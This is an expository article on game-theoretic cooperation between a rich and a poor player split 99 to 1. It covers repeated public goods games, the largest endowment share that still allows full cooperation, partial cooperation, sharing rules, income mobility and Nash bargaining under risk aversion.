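# Cooperation between rich and poor players when one side holds nearly all the initial endowment

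## The question and the games used to study it

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. One of its oldest subjects is cooperation between players who care only about their own payoffs. Most of this work assumes that the players start out equal, although real partners often don't. An employer and a single worker can gain by working together, as can a large state and a small one, but one side usually starts with far more and could manage far better alone than the other could.

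In an extreme case, one player receives 99 units of a resource, such as money, grain or hours of free time, and the other receives 1. Each player decides how much to put into a common venture that produces more than goes into it. A player's *endowment* is what they receive before choosing, and their *endowment share* is that amount divided by the total, here 0.99 for the rich player and 0.01 for the poor one. Can the two cooperate if neither cares what happens to the other? The poor player has almost nothing to offer or withhold, and the rich player can live comfortably without the venture. Even so, the pair miss out on a large gain if the 99 units are never invested.

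### One round

The difficulty is sharpest in a social dilemma, which Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, defined by two properties. Each person gets more by defecting (refusing to cooperate) whatever the others do, but everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. One of Dawes's examples is a pollution alert in Eugene, Oregon, when residents are asked to cycle or walk. One car adds almost nothing to the smog, so each resident does better by driving, but if everyone drives, they are all worse off than if they had left their cars at home.

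The usual way to put such a dilemma into numbers is the *linear public goods game*. In the version for two players, each player contributes some part of the endowment and keeps the rest. The rules multiply every contributed unit by a factor r, the *productivity*, and split the product equally, no matter who gave what. With e for a player's endowment and c for the amount contributed, player 1 receives

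payoff₁ = (e₁ − c₁) + r(c₁ + c₂) / 2

and player 2 receives the same with the labels swapped. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, work with a more general form, in which there can be any number of players and each can have a different productivity. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, start from pairs. Both teams set r at 1.6 for pairs of equally productive players, and 1.6 will do for the 99-to-1 pair as well.

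When r is 1.6, each contributed unit becomes 1.6 units, of which the giver and the other player each receive 0.8. Economists call this 0.8 the *marginal per capita return*, which is r divided by the number of players. The giver loses 0.2 units on each unit contributed, while the pair gains 0.6. Individual and joint interests conflict in this way only when r is between 1 and the number of players. If r were below 1, contributing would reduce the players' combined payoff, and if it were above 2 in a two-player game, givers would get back more than they contributed.

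Suppose for the moment that each player can give only everything or nothing. There are four possible outcomes, with the rich player's payoff first in each cell:

| | Poor player gives 1 | Poor player gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rich player gives 99 | 80 and 80 | 79.2 and 80.2 |
| Rich player gives 0 | 99.8 and 0.8 | 99 and 1 |

If the poor player gives, the rich player gets 80 by giving and 99.8 by keeping. If the poor player keeps, the rich player gets 79.2 by giving and 99 by keeping. The poor player faces the same kind of choice on a tiny scale, getting 80 by giving and 80.2 by keeping if the rich player gives, and 0.8 by giving and 1 by keeping if the rich player keeps. So each player does better by giving nothing, whatever the other does. Both giving nothing is therefore the only *Nash equilibrium* of the single round, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player could gain by changing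 alone. The two players then have 100 units between them, when they would have had 160 if both had given.

Under full cooperation, every player contributes their whole endowment and, as Wang and colleagues point out, both receive the same payoff whatever they started with. Splitting the 160 units equally raises the poor player from 1 unit to 80 but lowers the rich player from 99 to 80, leaving the rich player 19 units worse off than without the venture.

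Whether this is still a social dilemma depends on the definition. It is one for Hauser and colleagues, who require only that total welfare is highest when everyone cooperates while each individual prefers to defect. It is not one under Dawes's definition, because one of the two players is worse off when both cooperate than when both defect. Nor is it a prisoner's dilemma, the classic two-player, two-move version of the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) allows the two players' payoffs to differ, but only if both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In an ordinary dilemma, both players want to escape mutual defection but lack a way to trust each other. At 99 to 1, with everything pooled and the product split equally, the rich player prefers mutual defection.

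Both players can gain from a smaller deal. If each gives one unit, the product is 3.2 and each gets 1.6 of it. The rich player ends with 99.6 and the poor player with 1.6, so both have gained 0.6. Their *absolute contributions* are equal, but their *relative contributions*, the amounts as fractions of their endowments, are very different, since the poor player has given everything and the rich player about one per cent. This is *partial cooperation*. Its *surplus*, the amount by which joint payoffs exceed what the players would have had without cooperating, is only 1.2 units, compared with 60 under full cooperation.

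Some shared goods, such as a bridge, provide no benefit until contributions reach a certain level. Wang and colleagues also study a *threshold public goods game*, in which each player gets a fixed reward only if total contributions reach a set amount. Giving can then be in a player's own interest even in a single round, because a player who holds back may lose the reward. The players' problem is more about how much each should give than whether to give at all.

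### Playing again

A poor player can respond to a refusal only if the game has more than one round. In each round of a *repeated game*, the players receive their endowments, choose how much to give, and see what the other gave. Hauser and colleagues compare the endowment to a regular income. A rich player who gives away all 99 units receives another 99 in the next round. A poor player who ends a round with 80 units starts the next with a single unit, because money does not carry over.

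After each round, another follows with probability δ, the *continuation probability*. The game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so a δ of 0.5 means two rounds and a δ of 0.9 means ten. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it makes little mathematical difference whether δ is the chance of another round or a discount factor that players apply to later payoffs. A value near 1 can therefore describe a long relationship or patient players.

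The open ending matters because cooperation never starts if both players know which round is the last. In that round, both keep everything because their choices can't affect later play. Expecting this, they also keep everything in the round before, and the same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to every earlier round. With an open ending, there is no known last round from which to start this reasoning.

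In a repeated game, each player chooses a strategy, which is a complete rule for what to give in every round, depending on everything that has happened so far. In the best-known strategy, *Tit-for-Tat*, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move in each later round. Tit-for-Tat won both of the computer tournaments that made Robert Axelrod's work on cooperation famous in the early 1980s.

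When players have unequal endowments, copying can mean matching either the amount or the fraction of the endowment that the other player gave. Wang and colleagues describe a proportional version, in which each player gives the same fraction of their endowment as the other gave last time. If the poor player gives half a unit, a rich player with 99 times the endowment gives 49.5 units under this rule, but only half a unit when copying absolute amounts. The two rules are the same when endowments are equal.

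*Grim* is a harsher strategy. A Grim player gives their whole endowment until someone gives less than all of theirs, and nothing after that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash described the idea in a comment on a 1950 experiment in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row.

The way Grim sustains cooperation is easiest to see when each player has an endowment of 50. Under full cooperation, each player earns 80 per round. A player who suddenly keeps everything gets 90 in that round, 50 from the units kept and 40 from the other player's contribution, but only 50 in every later round, because nobody contributes any more. Defecting therefore gains 10 units once and loses 30 in each later round, and the loss outweighs the gain whenever δ is above one quarter. The calculation is very different when endowments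 are split 99 to 1. Hauser and colleagues prove that, for any given δ, no equilibrium supports full cooperation once one player's share is too large.

A Nash equilibrium can sustain cooperation through a threat that a player would be foolish to carry out, because the occasion to do so never arises. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, credit Reinhard Selten with the *subgame perfect equilibrium*, which rules out such threats. It requires the players' strategies to be best replies to each other after every possible history of the game, including histories that those strategies would never produce.

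Grim meets this standard in the 50–50 game if δ is high enough. Once both players have stopped giving for good, a player who gave a unit would only lose 0.2, so the punishment is in the punisher's own interest. Tit-for-Tat generally fails it. If one Tit-for-Tat player somehow defects against another and the other retaliates, the two will take turns defecting forever. If the future matters enough, the injured player would do better to keep giving.

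### Negotiating the split

In all these games, players cannot make binding agreements, so a promise to give later is credible only to the extent that later rounds give the player a reason to keep it. Players also cannot choose how to divide the product, because the rules split it in half.

Bargaining changes both of these things. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way, where neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. They negotiate, and any agreement they reach is binding. Kuhn and colleagues credit Nash with distinguishing *cooperative games*, in which players can make enforceable agreements, from *non-cooperative games*, in which they can't. The names are misleading because players can also cooperate in non-cooperative games, and every repeated game described above is non-cooperative.

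In a bargaining game, the 99-to-1 pair negotiates over whether to pool their endowments and how to divide the result. If the talks fail, they keep 99 and 1, which is called the *disagreement point*. If they agree to pool everything, they have 160 units to divide as they like, and both gain as long as the rich player gets more than 99 and the poor player more than 1. For example, both would gain from a contract for 110 and 50 or one for 150 and 10, even though the rich player loses 19 units when the rules split the 160 units equally. Both players therefore have a reason to pool, but they disagree about which contract to sign. Nash proposed choosing the contract that maximises the product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point.

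The distinction between the two kinds of game is not strict. Nash also suggested treating the negotiation itself as a larger non-cooperative game, with each step of the talks as a move. This approach, called the Nash program, lets researchers study what bargaining power consists of instead of assuming an answer.

### What it means for cooperation to emerge

People who say that cooperation can or cannot emerge between unequal players may have quite different things in mind.

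They may mean that some pattern of giving leaves both players with more than they would have had alone. The 99-to-1 pair both gain if each gives one unit, but not if each gives everything and the rules split the product equally. Arithmetic is enough to check this, without a theory of how the players behave.

They may mean that cooperation is *stable*, so that neither player gains by stopping once both are cooperating. Hauser and colleagues call full cooperation "feasible" when there is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which all players give their whole endowments in every round. Cooperation can benefit both players without being stable, as it does when the 50–50 pair meet only once. In the linear game, however, stable cooperation always leaves each player at least as well off as going it alone, because a player who would do worse could give nothing instead.

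Or they may mean that players who are not yet cooperating will start to. Stability doesn't guarantee this, because repeated games have many equilibria. Wang and colleagues find infinitely many in each game they study, and in the linear game one of them is for both players never to give anything. Once the players have settled into that pattern, neither has a reason to start giving, even if both would earn more in another equilibrium.

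Proving that a cooperative equilibrium exists does not show that anyone will play it, so Hauser and colleagues ask separately whether cooperation can "evolve". They study this by simulation. From time to time, a simulated player compares the payoff of its current strategy with the payoff that a randomly chosen alternative would have brought, and the better the alternative, the more likely the player is to switch. Experimenters can study the same question by having people play the game. A pair who never start cooperating in the laboratory may still have had a cooperative equilibrium available.

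### Measuring the inequality

The endowment share fully describes the inequality in a pair, but not in a larger group. For larger groups, researchers usually use the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everybody has the same and comes close to 1 when one member of a large group has everything. It is the average difference between the holdings of two randomly drawn members, divided by twice the average holding, where the same member can be drawn twice. In the 99-to-1 pair, the two draws pick different players half the time, and those players are 98 units apart, so the average difference is 49. The average holding is 50, so the coefficient is 49 divided by 100, or 0.49.

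When one player holds a share s of the endowment and the other n − 1 players divide the rest equally, the Gini coefficient is s − 1/n. If the rich player holds 99 per cent, the coefficient is 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49 for a pair and 0.99 − 0.25 = 0.74 for a group of four.

The shortcut also shows how easily the coefficient can mislead in small groups. Even if one player held everything, it could not rise above 0.5 in a pair or 0.75 in a group of four. A coefficient of 0.49 is therefore close to the maximum for a pair, and it means that one player holds 99 per cent of the endowment. A country with the same coefficient would be very unequal, but its richest household would own nowhere near that share.

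Wang and colleagues compute the coefficient twice for each pair, on the endowments before play and on the payoffs afterwards, to see whether the game has narrowed the gap. Full cooperation in the linear game would reduce it to zero. Their unequal pairs receive 36 and 12 units, so the richer player holds a share of 0.75 and the coefficient is 0.25. Hauser and colleagues use the same three-to-one ratio in their experiment. The 99-to-1 pair is far more unequal than this.

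## Repeated-game theory: how much inequality reciprocity can bear

In a repeated game, a player who stops giving risks losing what the other player gives. A poor player has very little to withhold, so a rich player risks little by stopping. Hauser and colleagues turned this idea into an exact condition for full cooperation, which takes only a few steps to derive for two players.

### The largest share that allows full cooperation

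In every round, the rich player receives an endowment of s and the poor player receives 1 − s. Both have productivity r and use Grim. Suppose the rich player considers giving nothing from this round on.

Each contributed unit returns r/2 to the giver, so it costs 1 − r/2. By stopping, the rich player saves (1 − r/2)s in this round and in every round after it. What the rich player loses is half of everything the poor player's contributions would have produced, which is r(1 − s)/2 per round. This loss starts one round later than the saving, because the poor player can respond only after seeing the first refusal. A delay of one round multiplies the value of the whole stream of losses by δ. Continuing to give is therefore at least as good as stopping when

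δ · r(1 − s)/2 ≥ (1 − r/2) · s

The poor player's condition has the same form, with s and 1 − s swapped. It is easier to meet, because the poor player has less to save and more to lose. Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium exactly when the rich player's condition holds. Solving it for s gives

s ≤ δr / (2 − r + δr)

In the 99-to-1 pair with r at 1.6, full cooperation costs the rich player 19.8 units per round, and the poor player's single unit brings the rich player only 0.8, so the pair cannot sustain full cooperation however patient the players are. With a 75–25 split, the cost is 15 units and the benefit 20, so the pair can sustain full cooperation if δ is at least 0.75. An equal pair needs a δ of only 0.25.

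As δ approaches 1, the largest share of the endowment that one player can hold while full cooperation remains possible approaches r/2. Full cooperation turns a total endowment of 1 into r, and each player receives half. A player who starts with more than r/2 therefore loses in every round of full cooperation, however long the relationship lasts. When r is 1.6, for example, full cooperation turns 100 units into 160 and gives each player 80, so a player who starts with more than 80 will refuse.

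The largest share the rich player can hold under full cooperation depends on productivity and patience as follows:

| Productivity r | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | no split works | 57% | 60% |
| 1.6 | 67% | 78% | 80% |
| 1.9 | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| 1.98 | 98.0% | 98.9% | 99% |

A pair split 99 to 1 therefore needs a productivity above 1.98, close to the value of 2 at which the dilemma disappears. Just above 1.98 the players must be extremely patient, but the δ they need falls quickly as r rises, to about 0.75 when r is 1.985 and about one half when r is 1.99. At 1.99 the rich player gets back 99.5 per cent of every unit contributed and so gains little by withholding it.

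Larger groups tolerate less concentration. With n equally productive players, the same steps show that the largest share one player can hold under full cooperation approaches r/n, the marginal per capita return, as δ approaches 1. If r is 1.6 in a group of four, no member can hold more than 40 per cent of the total endowment under full cooperation.

### The general theorem

Hauser and colleagues prove that no other strategy can sustain full cooperation where Grim, the strategy both players have used so far, fails. In any equilibrium with full cooperation, a player who switched to giving nothing forever would benefit from the others' contributions for one more round. After that, the player would still receive at least their own endowment each round, because nobody can take it away. Grim holds a defector to exactly this minimum, so no other strategy can punish defection more severely.

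Their general theorem extends beyond the linear game to any game that meets four assumptions. For any such game and any given δ, there is a share of the endowment below 100 per cent beyond which full cooperation cannot be an equilibrium. One assumption is that payoffs change continuously with endowments and contributions. The other three describe a social dilemma. When a player with a positive endowment gives more, the other players gain, the giver loses and the group's total payoff rises.

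The proof starts from the extreme case in which one player holds everything. The others have nothing to contribute and therefore nothing to withhold, while the player with everything gains by keeping it. The condition for cooperation therefore fails by a clear margin. Because payoffs change continuously, it must also fail when the others hold a very small amount. The argument does not require equal productivities or a linear game, but it does not establish how small that amount must be, which could be 20 per cent of the total or a tenth of one per cent.

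In the Nautilus interview *How Inequality Imperils Cooperation* (2020), Christian Hilbe, one of the researchers behind the theorem, said of a 99 per cent split that "we will never get cooperation started", because the rich player has so little to gain from the poor one. This is correct for full cooperation at a productivity of 1.6, but too strong as a general claim about 99 per cent, since the limit can be higher than that when productivity is high enough. Hilbe also called the result "very robust", which is true in the sense that some limit always exists.

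The theorem also doesn't cover many threshold games, because their payoffs jump at the target and giving can be in a player's own interest. Its most important limit for very unequal pairs is that it covers only full cooperation. At 99 to 1, this means the rich player gives 99 units for every one from the poor player. A pair that can't sustain this might still be able to sustain a smaller exchange.

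### What a 99-to-1 pair can sustain

Suppose that in every round the rich player gives an amount c_R and the poor player an amount c_P. If either gives less than agreed, both stop for good. The earlier comparison still works with these amounts in place of the endowments. The rich player saves (1 − r/2)c_R per round by stopping and, one round later, starts to lose r·c_P/2 per round. The rich player keeps to the agreement as long as

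c_R ≤ δ · r/(2 − r) · c_P

and the poor player as long as the same holds with c_R and c_P swapped. Hübner, Hilbe and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Dependent Strategies in Repeated Asymmetric Public Goods Games*, give these limits in a more general form that also allows for different productivities. Endowments don't appear in them at all. They matter only because nobody can give more than they have.

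When r is 1.6, r/(2 − r) is 4. Very patient players can therefore sustain any exchange in which neither gives more than about four times as much as the other. The poor player has only one unit to give, so the rich player gives at most 4. For the 99-to-1 pair, the model's equations lead to the following figures, with δ close to 1:

| Rich player gives | Poor player gives | Rich player's gain | Poor player's gain | Surplus |
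|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

These figures are calculated from the model; Hübner and colleagues do not report them. They show that cooperation is possible at 99 to 1, but that it creates a surplus of at most 3 units per round, compared with 60 under full cooperation. The rich player can gain at most 0.75 units, which is less than one per cent of their endowment, while the poor player can end up with four times as much as before.

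The two players also want very different exchanges. The surplus is largest when the rich player gives 4, but then all of it goes to the poor player. The rich player does best by giving a quarter of a unit, just enough to keep the poor player in the exchange.

Reducing both players' contributions by the same proportion would not make cooperation sustainable. If each gave one per cent of their endowment, the rich player would contribute 0.99 units at a cost of about 0.2 and receive 0.008 from the poor player's contribution, the same ratio of cost to benefit as under full cooperation. According to Hübner and colleagues, multiplying everyone's contributions by the same factor never changes whether players can sustain them. The 99-to-1 pair can cooperate only if the rich player gives a much smaller fraction of their endowment than the poor player does, which a norm of equal percentages, however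 low, would rule out.

Inequality limits the size of the exchange, but it doesn't raise the minimum patience (δ) that the players need to cooperate. At a productivity of 1.6, each player's contribution can be at most 4δ times the other's. If δ is below one quarter, each would have to give less than the other, which is impossible unless both give nothing. Above one quarter, a small exchange of equal amounts is stable whether the endowments are split 50–50 or 99–1. Hübner and colleagues show that in every linear game, the existence of an equilibrium with positive contributions depends on the productivities and δ, but not on the endowments.

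Hübner and colleagues found that when players can't save, steady contributions reach the highest joint payoff that any equilibrium allows. No equilibrium in which contributions vary from round to round does better, even if one player gives more at first in return for larger contributions later. If the 99-to-1 pair has a δ of 0.9, the rich player gives at most 3.6 units and the surplus is at most 2.76.

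Savings help a little in another version of the model, where players can save part of their endowment and earn interest that exactly offsets their impatience. Hübner and colleagues prove that savings raise the highest joint payoff whenever players can't achieve full cooperation without them. At a δ of 0.9, the poor player could save the first unit and contribute about 1.11 units in each later round. The rich player would then gain more from future rounds and so be willing to contribute 4 units each round. The surplus, again calculated from the model, rises from 2.76 to 3. It can't rise further, because the rich player would then be better off alone.

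### The folk theorem

The *folk theorem* seems to contradict all this, because it is usually taken to mean that patient players can sustain almost any outcome. *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas* (Hübner, Staab and colleagues, 2024) states that if δ is close enough to 1, players can sustain any *individually rational* outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Individually rational means that every player gets at least as much as they could secure on their own.

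When the endowment is split 99 to 1, the folk theorem doesn't guarantee full cooperation. Cooperating fully would leave the rich player with 80 units instead of 99, so it isn't individually rational for that player.

The folk theorem also shows that, even when both players are very patient, the unequal pair's equilibrium payoffs fill only a thin triangle on a graph of the rich player's payoff against the poor player's. At one corner, neither player gives anything, so the rich player keeps 99 and the poor player keeps 1. At the second, the rich player takes the whole gain, and the payoffs are 99.75 and 1. At the third, the poor player takes the whole gain, and the payoffs are 99 and 4.

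Wang and colleagues drew the corresponding areas for their own pairs, whose endowments were split three to one. At that level of inequality, full cooperation is an equilibrium in the linear game when the players are equally productive or the richer player is more productive, but not when the richer player is less productive.

### When the players differ in productivity

A player's productivity affects both sides of the condition for cooperation. The more productive the rich player is, the less it costs them to give, because more of each unit comes back. The more productive the poor player is, the more the rich player loses if the poor player stops. With r_R for the rich player's productivity and r_P for the poor player's, the largest share that the rich player can hold becomes

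δ · r_P / (2 − r_R + δ · r_P)

Hauser and colleagues used productivities of 1.9 and 1.3 in their experiment. As δ approaches 1, the limit on the rich player's share of the endowment is 93 per cent if the rich player is more productive (*aligned inequality*) and 73 per cent if the rich player is less productive (*misaligned inequality*). A three-to-one split gives the rich player 75 per cent, slightly above the misaligned limit.

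When players differ in productivity, an equal split of the endowment is also no longer the best starting point. Hübner, Staab and colleagues distinguish two ways of choosing the endowments, which lead to different splits.

The *resilience-maximising* distribution is the one that allows full cooperation at the lowest possible δ. For two players with productivities r₁ and r₂, the ratio of their endowments should be

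e₁/e₂ = √( r₂(2 − r₂) / (r₁(2 − r₁)) )

The formula, which Hauser and colleagues had already found for pairs, comes from comparing the two players' conditions. Player 1's condition sets an upper limit on e₁/e₂, since a player with too much of the endowment will defect. Player 2's condition sets a lower limit for the same reason. As δ falls, the two limits move towards each other, and the last ratio that still supports cooperation is the one at which they meet, where both players are equally close to defecting.

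The *efficiency-maximising* distribution gives the highest joint payoff under full cooperation at a given δ. Each unit of endowment moved to the more productive player raises that payoff, so the maximum comes at the point where moving any more would make that player defect. For a pair, the more productive player's share at that point is exactly the largest share given by the formula above.

With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the two approaches lead to quite different splits:

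| Share of the more productive player | Lowest δ for full cooperation | Joint payoff from 100 units if both give everything |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (misaligned) | none | 145 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 160 |
| 69% (resilience-maximising) | 0.17 | 171 |
| 75% (aligned) | 0.23 | 175 |
| 92.1% (efficiency-maximising at δ = 0.9) | 0.90 | 185 |
| 99% | none | 189 |

Moving from 69 to 92.1 per cent raises the joint payoff by about 14 units, but full cooperation then stops being an equilibrium if δ drops even slightly below 0.9. Hübner, Staab and colleagues prove that the efficiency-maximising distribution is the more unequal of the two unless all players are equally productive or δ is so low that only one distribution supports full cooperation.

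Neither approach comes close to 99 per cent in this example, and even a very productive poor player would change little. Since productivity must stay below 2, the formula allows a share of 99 per cent only if the rich player's productivity is above about 1.98, which means the rich player recovers almost 99 per cent of what they contribute.

Hübner, Staab and colleagues describe a three-player game with productivities of 2.999, 2.699 and 2.499, close to the maximum of 3. The resilience-maximising distribution gives almost the whole endowment to the most productive player, and full cooperation is possible at a δ of just 0.005. That player gets back 2.999 divided by 3, or nearly all, of each unit contributed, so a tiny threat is enough to sustain cooperation. In a six-player version with two players at each productivity, the product is split six ways. The best distribution is then almost equal,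 and the lowest δ that allows full cooperation rises to 0.238.

Productivity also affects how much a 99-to-1 pair can achieve through partial cooperation. If the rich player's productivity is 1.9 and the poor player's 1.3, the rich player will give up to 13 times as much as the poor player when δ is near 1. The surplus is then 12 units, four times as large as when both have a productivity of 1.6. If the productivities are swapped, the rich player gives at most about 2.7 units and the surplus is only 1.7.

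### A chance of changing places

In all these games, the rich player knows they will stay rich in every later round. If they were unsure of this, they might have a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on what the poor player can withhold today.

Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado (2025), in *The sustainability of contribution norms with income dynamics*, study players who can swap incomes between rounds. In the simplest version, two players swap with probability m/2, where m measures *income mobility* and runs from 0 to 1. If m is 0, the rich player stays rich forever, and if m is 1, each player is equally likely to be rich or poor in the next round. A norm sets the fraction of each income that should go into a common pot, which the players split equally.

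The model assumes that an extra unit of money is worth more to a poor player than to a rich one, so a transfer from the rich player to the poor one raises their combined well-being. Unlike in the linear public goods game, sharing doesn't create more money, because nothing multiplies the contributions.

Without mobility, the norm always breaks down, because the rich player would pay in more than they got back in every round. With any mobility, sufficiently patient players can sustain it, and the more mobility there is, the less patience they need. The rich player's contributions work like insurance premiums, paid while rich so that the other player will pay if their positions are reversed.

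Greater inequality can make such an arrangement more stable, because it makes being poor without the insurance worse. Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado find that more inequality in future rounds makes the norm easier to sustain if the required fraction rises slowly with income. If the fraction rises steeply, more inequality can at first make the norm harder to sustain, because the burden on the rich player grows, before making it easier.

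The idea also applies to the 99-to-1 pair in the linear game. Suppose r is 1.6 and the players swap endowments with a probability of 1 in 100 after each round. Over a very long game without cooperation, each player's endowment averages 50 units per round, while full cooperation would give each of them 80. The payoffs imply that full cooperation is now an equilibrium if δ is at least about 0.97, which means an average of roughly 33 rounds. The players have only about a one in four chance of ever swapping in such a game, but that is enough because the rich player would lose so much in a swap. If the chance of swapping is 1 in 10 per round, a δ of about 0.76 is enough.

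In the model, the players swap positions purely by chance. If the rich player could use their wealth to prevent the swap, there would be no mobility and full cooperation would fail.

### Does the result depend on equal sharing?

The limit of r/2 comes from splitting the product in half. One objection is that the rich player, who supplies 99 per cent of the resources, would hardly agree to this. Perhaps the theory shows only that equal sharing is a bad rule for unequal partners.

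Hauser and colleagues also analyse a game in which players receive different fractions of the product. Let q be the rich player's fraction. Each unit contributed now returns qr to the rich player instead of r/2, and the condition for full cooperation becomes

δ · qr(1 − s) ≥ (1 − qr) · s

As δ approaches 1, the largest share of the endowment the rich player can hold without cooperation breaking down approaches qr. If r is 1.6, a rich player with 99 per cent of the endowment needs a q of at least 0.619, because a total endowment of 100 units becomes 160 when multiplied by r, and 61.9 per cent of 160 is about 99.

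Suppose the sharing rule gives the rich player 62 per cent. Under full cooperation, the rich player receives 99.2 units and the poor player 60.8. The rich player's net loss from giving falls from 19.8 units per round to 0.79, which is less than the 0.99 they receive from the poor player's single unit. Full cooperation is an equilibrium if δ is at least about 0.8. Raising the rich player's share by 12 percentage points increases the largest sustainable surplus from 3 units to 60.

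If the rich player's fraction of the common product is above 62.5 per cent, they gain by contributing whether or not the poor player cooperates. Each unit they contribute returns more than one unit to them, so they would give all 99 even in a single round with a partner who gave nothing. At 65 per cent, for example, they would end up with about 103 units, and the poor player would keep their own unit and receive more than 55 from the common product.

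The objection is therefore right about the numbers. The 80 per cent limit comes from equal sharing, and a different rule can make full cooperation possible at 99 to 1. The general theorem still holds, since for any fixed division that tempts both players to free-ride, qr is below 1 and some shares are too large for full cooperation. But this is partly true by definition, because the theorem assumes that every player loses by giving more, which excludes every division under which the rich player would gain by investing alone.

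## Bargaining theory: what changes when the split can be negotiated

The limit that inequality places on full cooperation disappears if the players choose the division themselves and a court enforces whatever they sign.

Pooling a total endowment of 1 creates a surplus of r − 1, however unequal the two endowments are. A contract that gives each player the value of their own endowment plus part of the surplus leaves both better off, whether the rich player starts with 60 per cent of the total or 99.99 per cent. If the players start with 99 and 1 and r is 1.6, splitting the surplus of 60 evenly leaves them with 129 and 31.

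The poor player does surprisingly well here, considering that 59.4 of the 60 units of surplus come from investing the rich player's endowment. The poor player mainly contributes consent. In the linear game, half of the product belongs to the poor player, so the rich player can't have more than half without the poor player's agreement. If the rich player could invest alone and keep everything, they would turn 99 units into 158.4. A deal would still benefit both, but they would have only 0.6 units to divide beyond what they could have separately.

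### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash proposed that two rational and equally skilled bargainers should expect to reach the contract with the largest product of their gains. He measured these gains in *utility*, a numerical scale that represents a person's preferences, including those between gambles. If someone is indifferent between 4 units for certain and a coin toss for 10 or nothing, the utility of 4 lies halfway between the utilities of 10 and nothing.

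As Volij and Winter (2002) explain in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, only one solution has all four of the properties that Nash asked for:

- No other possible agreement is better for both players.
- If nothing in the problem distinguishes the players, they get the same utility.
- Removing agreements that the players would not have chosen anyway leaves the outcome unchanged.
- The units chosen for either player's utility make no difference.

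In symbols, this solution maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the players' utilities under the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point.

Nash's proof begins by choosing units so that disagreement gives each player 0 and the agreement with the largest product of utilities gives each player 1. No agreement can then give the two players more than 2 in total, because some lottery between such an agreement and the one at (1, 1) would have a larger product. Nash then adds imaginary agreements until the set of possibilities is symmetric and its outer edge is the line where the utilities add up to 2. The first two properties leave only (1, 1) as the solution to this larger problem, and by the third, removing the imaginary agreements doesn't change the answer.

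When utility rises in proportion to money, the two players split the gain from an agreement equally. Suppose they own 99 and 1 units, and a joint project would bring in another 10. Each gets 5, so they end up with 104 and 6. Their original wealth doesn't affect the split because they keep it with or without the agreement.

In *Social Contract II*, Binmore (1988) argues that the solution predicts what self-interested players would agree to under ideal conditions. Binmore sees no merit in it as an ethical standard, and so rejects reading the equal profit as a principle of fairness. Binmore also describes a weighted version, in which each player's gain has an exponent that represents their bargaining power. Dropping the symmetry requirement allows these exponents to differ, but the remaining requirements don't determine their values.

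### Why a poor player may settle for less

Five units mean much more to someone who owns one unit than to someone who owns 99. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, under which doubling a person's wealth adds the same utility whether it rises from 1 to 2 or from 99 to 198.

If both players have logarithmic utility and the poor player gets x of the 10 units, the Nash solution maximises

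[ln(1 + x) − ln 1] × [ln(109 − x) − ln 99]

The maximum is at x ≈ 3.5, which leaves about 6.5 for the rich player. The poor player's wealth more than quadruples and the rich player's grows by less than 7 per cent, but the rich player still gets almost two thirds of the surplus.

The poor player's share falls as the surplus grows:

| Surplus | Poor player's gain | Poor player's share of the surplus |
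|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 46% |
| 10 | 3.5 | 35% |
| 60 | 16.8 | 28% |

When the surplus is small even compared with what the poor player already has, logarithmic utility is close to linear and the split is nearly equal. The last row shows the surplus from pooling everything in the linear game, which gives final payoffs of about 142 and 18, instead of the 129 and 31 that players with linear utility would agree on.

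The calculation is an example of a general result that Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981. As Rausser and Simon restate it in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (2016), a bargainer who is more risk-averse than another over all possible outcomes gets less from any given opponent. The result applies when the players divide a sure surplus. In the example, the players have the same utility function, but the poor player is more risk-averse because of the difference in wealth. Offered a choice between 4 units for certain and a coin toss for 10 or nothing, the rich player takes the coin toss and the poor player takes the 4 units.

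The same difference affects how hard each player bargains. Suppose they are about to split the 10 units equally, and each considers asking for another 0.1 at the risk of losing the whole deal. The rich player would accept a risk of up to about 1.9 per cent, but the poor player only about 0.9 per cent. At the Nash solution, both would accept the same risk, about 1.5 per cent.

Volij and Winter question this explanation. Nash's formula selects an outcome that involves no risk, so it isn't clear why attitudes to risk should matter. Alvin Roth's answer was that bargainers fear the talks will fail because they don't know what the other will do, but Nash's model doesn't include the probability of failure. Volij and Winter also apply Menahem Yaari's alternative theory of choice, which separates people's attitude to risk from the value they place on extra money. In that theory, making a risk-averse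 player more risk-averse doesn't change the division. The figure of 3.5 therefore depends on the standard theory, in which a single curve represents both attitude to risk and the value of extra money.

Rausser and Simon show that the standard result, that risk aversion weakens a bargainer, is also fragile. Fear of the worst outcomes is what weakens a bargainer, so a player who is more risk-averse than another about almost all gambles can still be the tougher bargainer if they are less risk-averse about gambles that might end in breakdown or something almost as bad.

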